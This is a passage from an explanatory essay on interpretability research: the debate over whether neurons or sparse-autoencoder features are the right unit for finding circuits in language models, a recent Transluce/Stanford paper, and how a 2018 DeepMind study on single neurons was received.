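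In late 2025, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, and Stanford released *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which disputes the assumption that circuits made of neurons in ordinary language models must be much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to an answer and kept the ones that contributed most. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, out of the hundreds of thousands in a typical model. By their measure, circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of autoencoder features, and finding them did not require training an autoencoder.

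This is compatible with superposition. On a narrow task such as verb agreement, most of a polysemantic neuron's meanings never come up, so it can behave like a neuron with one meaning. In the toy networks, too, features that tended to occur together got nearly separate directions. Elhage and colleagues had noted this and warned against relying on it, because guaranteeing that a model never deceives people requires an account that holds for all inputs. A small circuit of neurons explains one behaviour well, but it may reveal little about what the same neurons do on other tasks.

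The Transluce researchers also avoided the mistake that the 2018 study warned about. They picked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, rather than by how easy they were to describe, and worked out afterwards what the neurons represented.

As of 2026 the debate is unsettled, and the best unit seems to depend on the task. Neurons can be studied without first training another model to find them, and they work well for tracing a particular behaviour. Directions found with labelled examples are better for detecting a known concept, and sparse autoencoders are still a reasonable way to search for unknown ones. No group has shown that the units it proposes are the ones the network is built from, or that such units exist.

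### Did the 2018 study anticipate these doubts?

Later work on features cites the DeepMind study as an objection. *Zoom In* cites it and describes a sceptical literature in which meaningful features, when they exist, are less important than uninterpretable ones. That claim is stronger than what DeepMind found, although DeepMind's paper speculated along those lines. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites the study, together with Donnelly and Roegiest's study of the sentiment neuron, as scepticism about interpretable neurons. It adds that several researchers responded with extremely detailed studies of a few neurons, such as the curve detectors. The DeepMind study therefore probably helped raise the standard of evidence for claims about single neurons. *Toy Models* traces the idea of superposition to other sources, mainly the discovery of polysemantic neurons.

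The study correctly pointed out that researchers were choosing neurons because they were easy to describe, and that nobody had checked whether those neurons mattered. Its warning about searching for a neuron's ideal input has also held up fairly well. But it lacked the concept of a polysemantic neuron and offered no alternative to interpreting individual neurons.

The DeepMind paper was also not the first to question whether the neuron is the right unit of analysis. Szegedy and colleagues had argued in 2013 that single units have no special status, but the DeepMind paper doesn't cite them. The Transluce paper traces the point that representations need not align with neurons back to Paul Smolensky in 1986. Morcos and his co-authors did cite neuroscience research on mixed selectivity, which was probably a more natural starting point given their training.

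DeepMind's group observed that batch normalisation spread information about classes over more units, and suggested that this might help the network. Later researchers who build sparse autoencoders and sparse models try to undo that kind of spreading because it makes networks hard to understand. They can both be right, since the representation that works best for a network need not be the easiest for people to understand.

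Studies from the same period that compared whole populations of neurons came closer to the later view because, like the theory of superposition, they treated directions in activation space as the basic elements. But they looked for directions that two networks share, without trying to interpret them.
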